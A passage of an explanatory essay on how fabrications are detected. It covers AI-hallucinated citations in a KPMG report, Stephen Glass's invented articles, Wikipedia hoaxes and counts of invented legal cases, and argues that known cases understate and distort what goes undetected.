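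KPMG, another large firm, had similar trouble the following year. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that the firm's report was full of AI hallucinations, and also relayed a warning from GPTZero that invented citations were becoming more common. GPTZero sells software for finding them, so it has a commercial reason to examine a famous firm's report and publicise the result. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and anyone can check them by looking up the references, but it does affect which reports get examined.

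*Scientific American* cites a May 2026 *New York Times* article about *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI shapes public debate. The book's author acknowledged that it contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had invented or attributed to the wrong person.

### Fabrications that nobody has found

All these fabrications are known because somebody caught them. An invented remark that no one questioned can't appear in a history of journalism scandals, and a false precedent that both sides overlooked isn't in Charlotin's database. Case reports can therefore show how fabrications are caught, but not how often they are missed.

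Known cases can also give a false idea of what people invent. Suppose writers invent 500 organisations and 500 private conversations, and readers expose 40% of the organisations but only 2% of the conversations. The known cases would be 200 organisations and 10 conversations. Someone who studied only those cases would conclude that 95% of fabrications involve organisations, and that looking up names catches nearly everything.

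How quickly Glass's fabrications were found out may have depended on how much in them could be looked up. "Hack Heaven" named a company, a law and several organisations, and it was exposed within days of Penenberg's first searches. Glass's article about a robbery he claimed to have witnessed in a taxi contained little that could be looked up. Lane suspected during his 1998 investigation that it was invented, but Glass did not admit this until he applied to practise law in California nearly a decade later.

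That application allows a rare comparison between an investigation and a confession. Lane spent three or four weeks reviewing all 42 articles, knowing that Glass was a fabricator, and concluded that 27 contained inventions. Glass later identified four more that Lane had not suspected. If Lane was right about his 27, he found at most 27 of 31, or 87%. The true figure may be lower, because Glass testified that "all but a handful" of the 42 contained fabrications. Confessions can also be incomplete. In his earlier application to practise in New York, Glass listed only 20 fabricated articles from all the publications he wrote for.

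The Wikipedia figures have the same limitation despite their size. Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour, but that percentage covers only hoaxes that somebody eventually discovered. If 21,218 hoaxes had been discovered and another 5,000 were still online, the share of all hoaxes flagged within an hour would be 73%. No one knows how many are still online, and the article about Steve Moertel would have stayed online if the researchers hadn't built a program to search for hoaxes.

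The levelling off in Charlotin's count is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Lawyers may have become more careful, but opponents may also have stopped reporting every invented case, or judges may have begun to deal with some of them without a written decision. The database counts decisions, so any of these changes could produce the same levelling off. To estimate how many invented cases go undetected, someone would have to take a random sample of filings, including those that nobody has complained about, and look up every case they cite.
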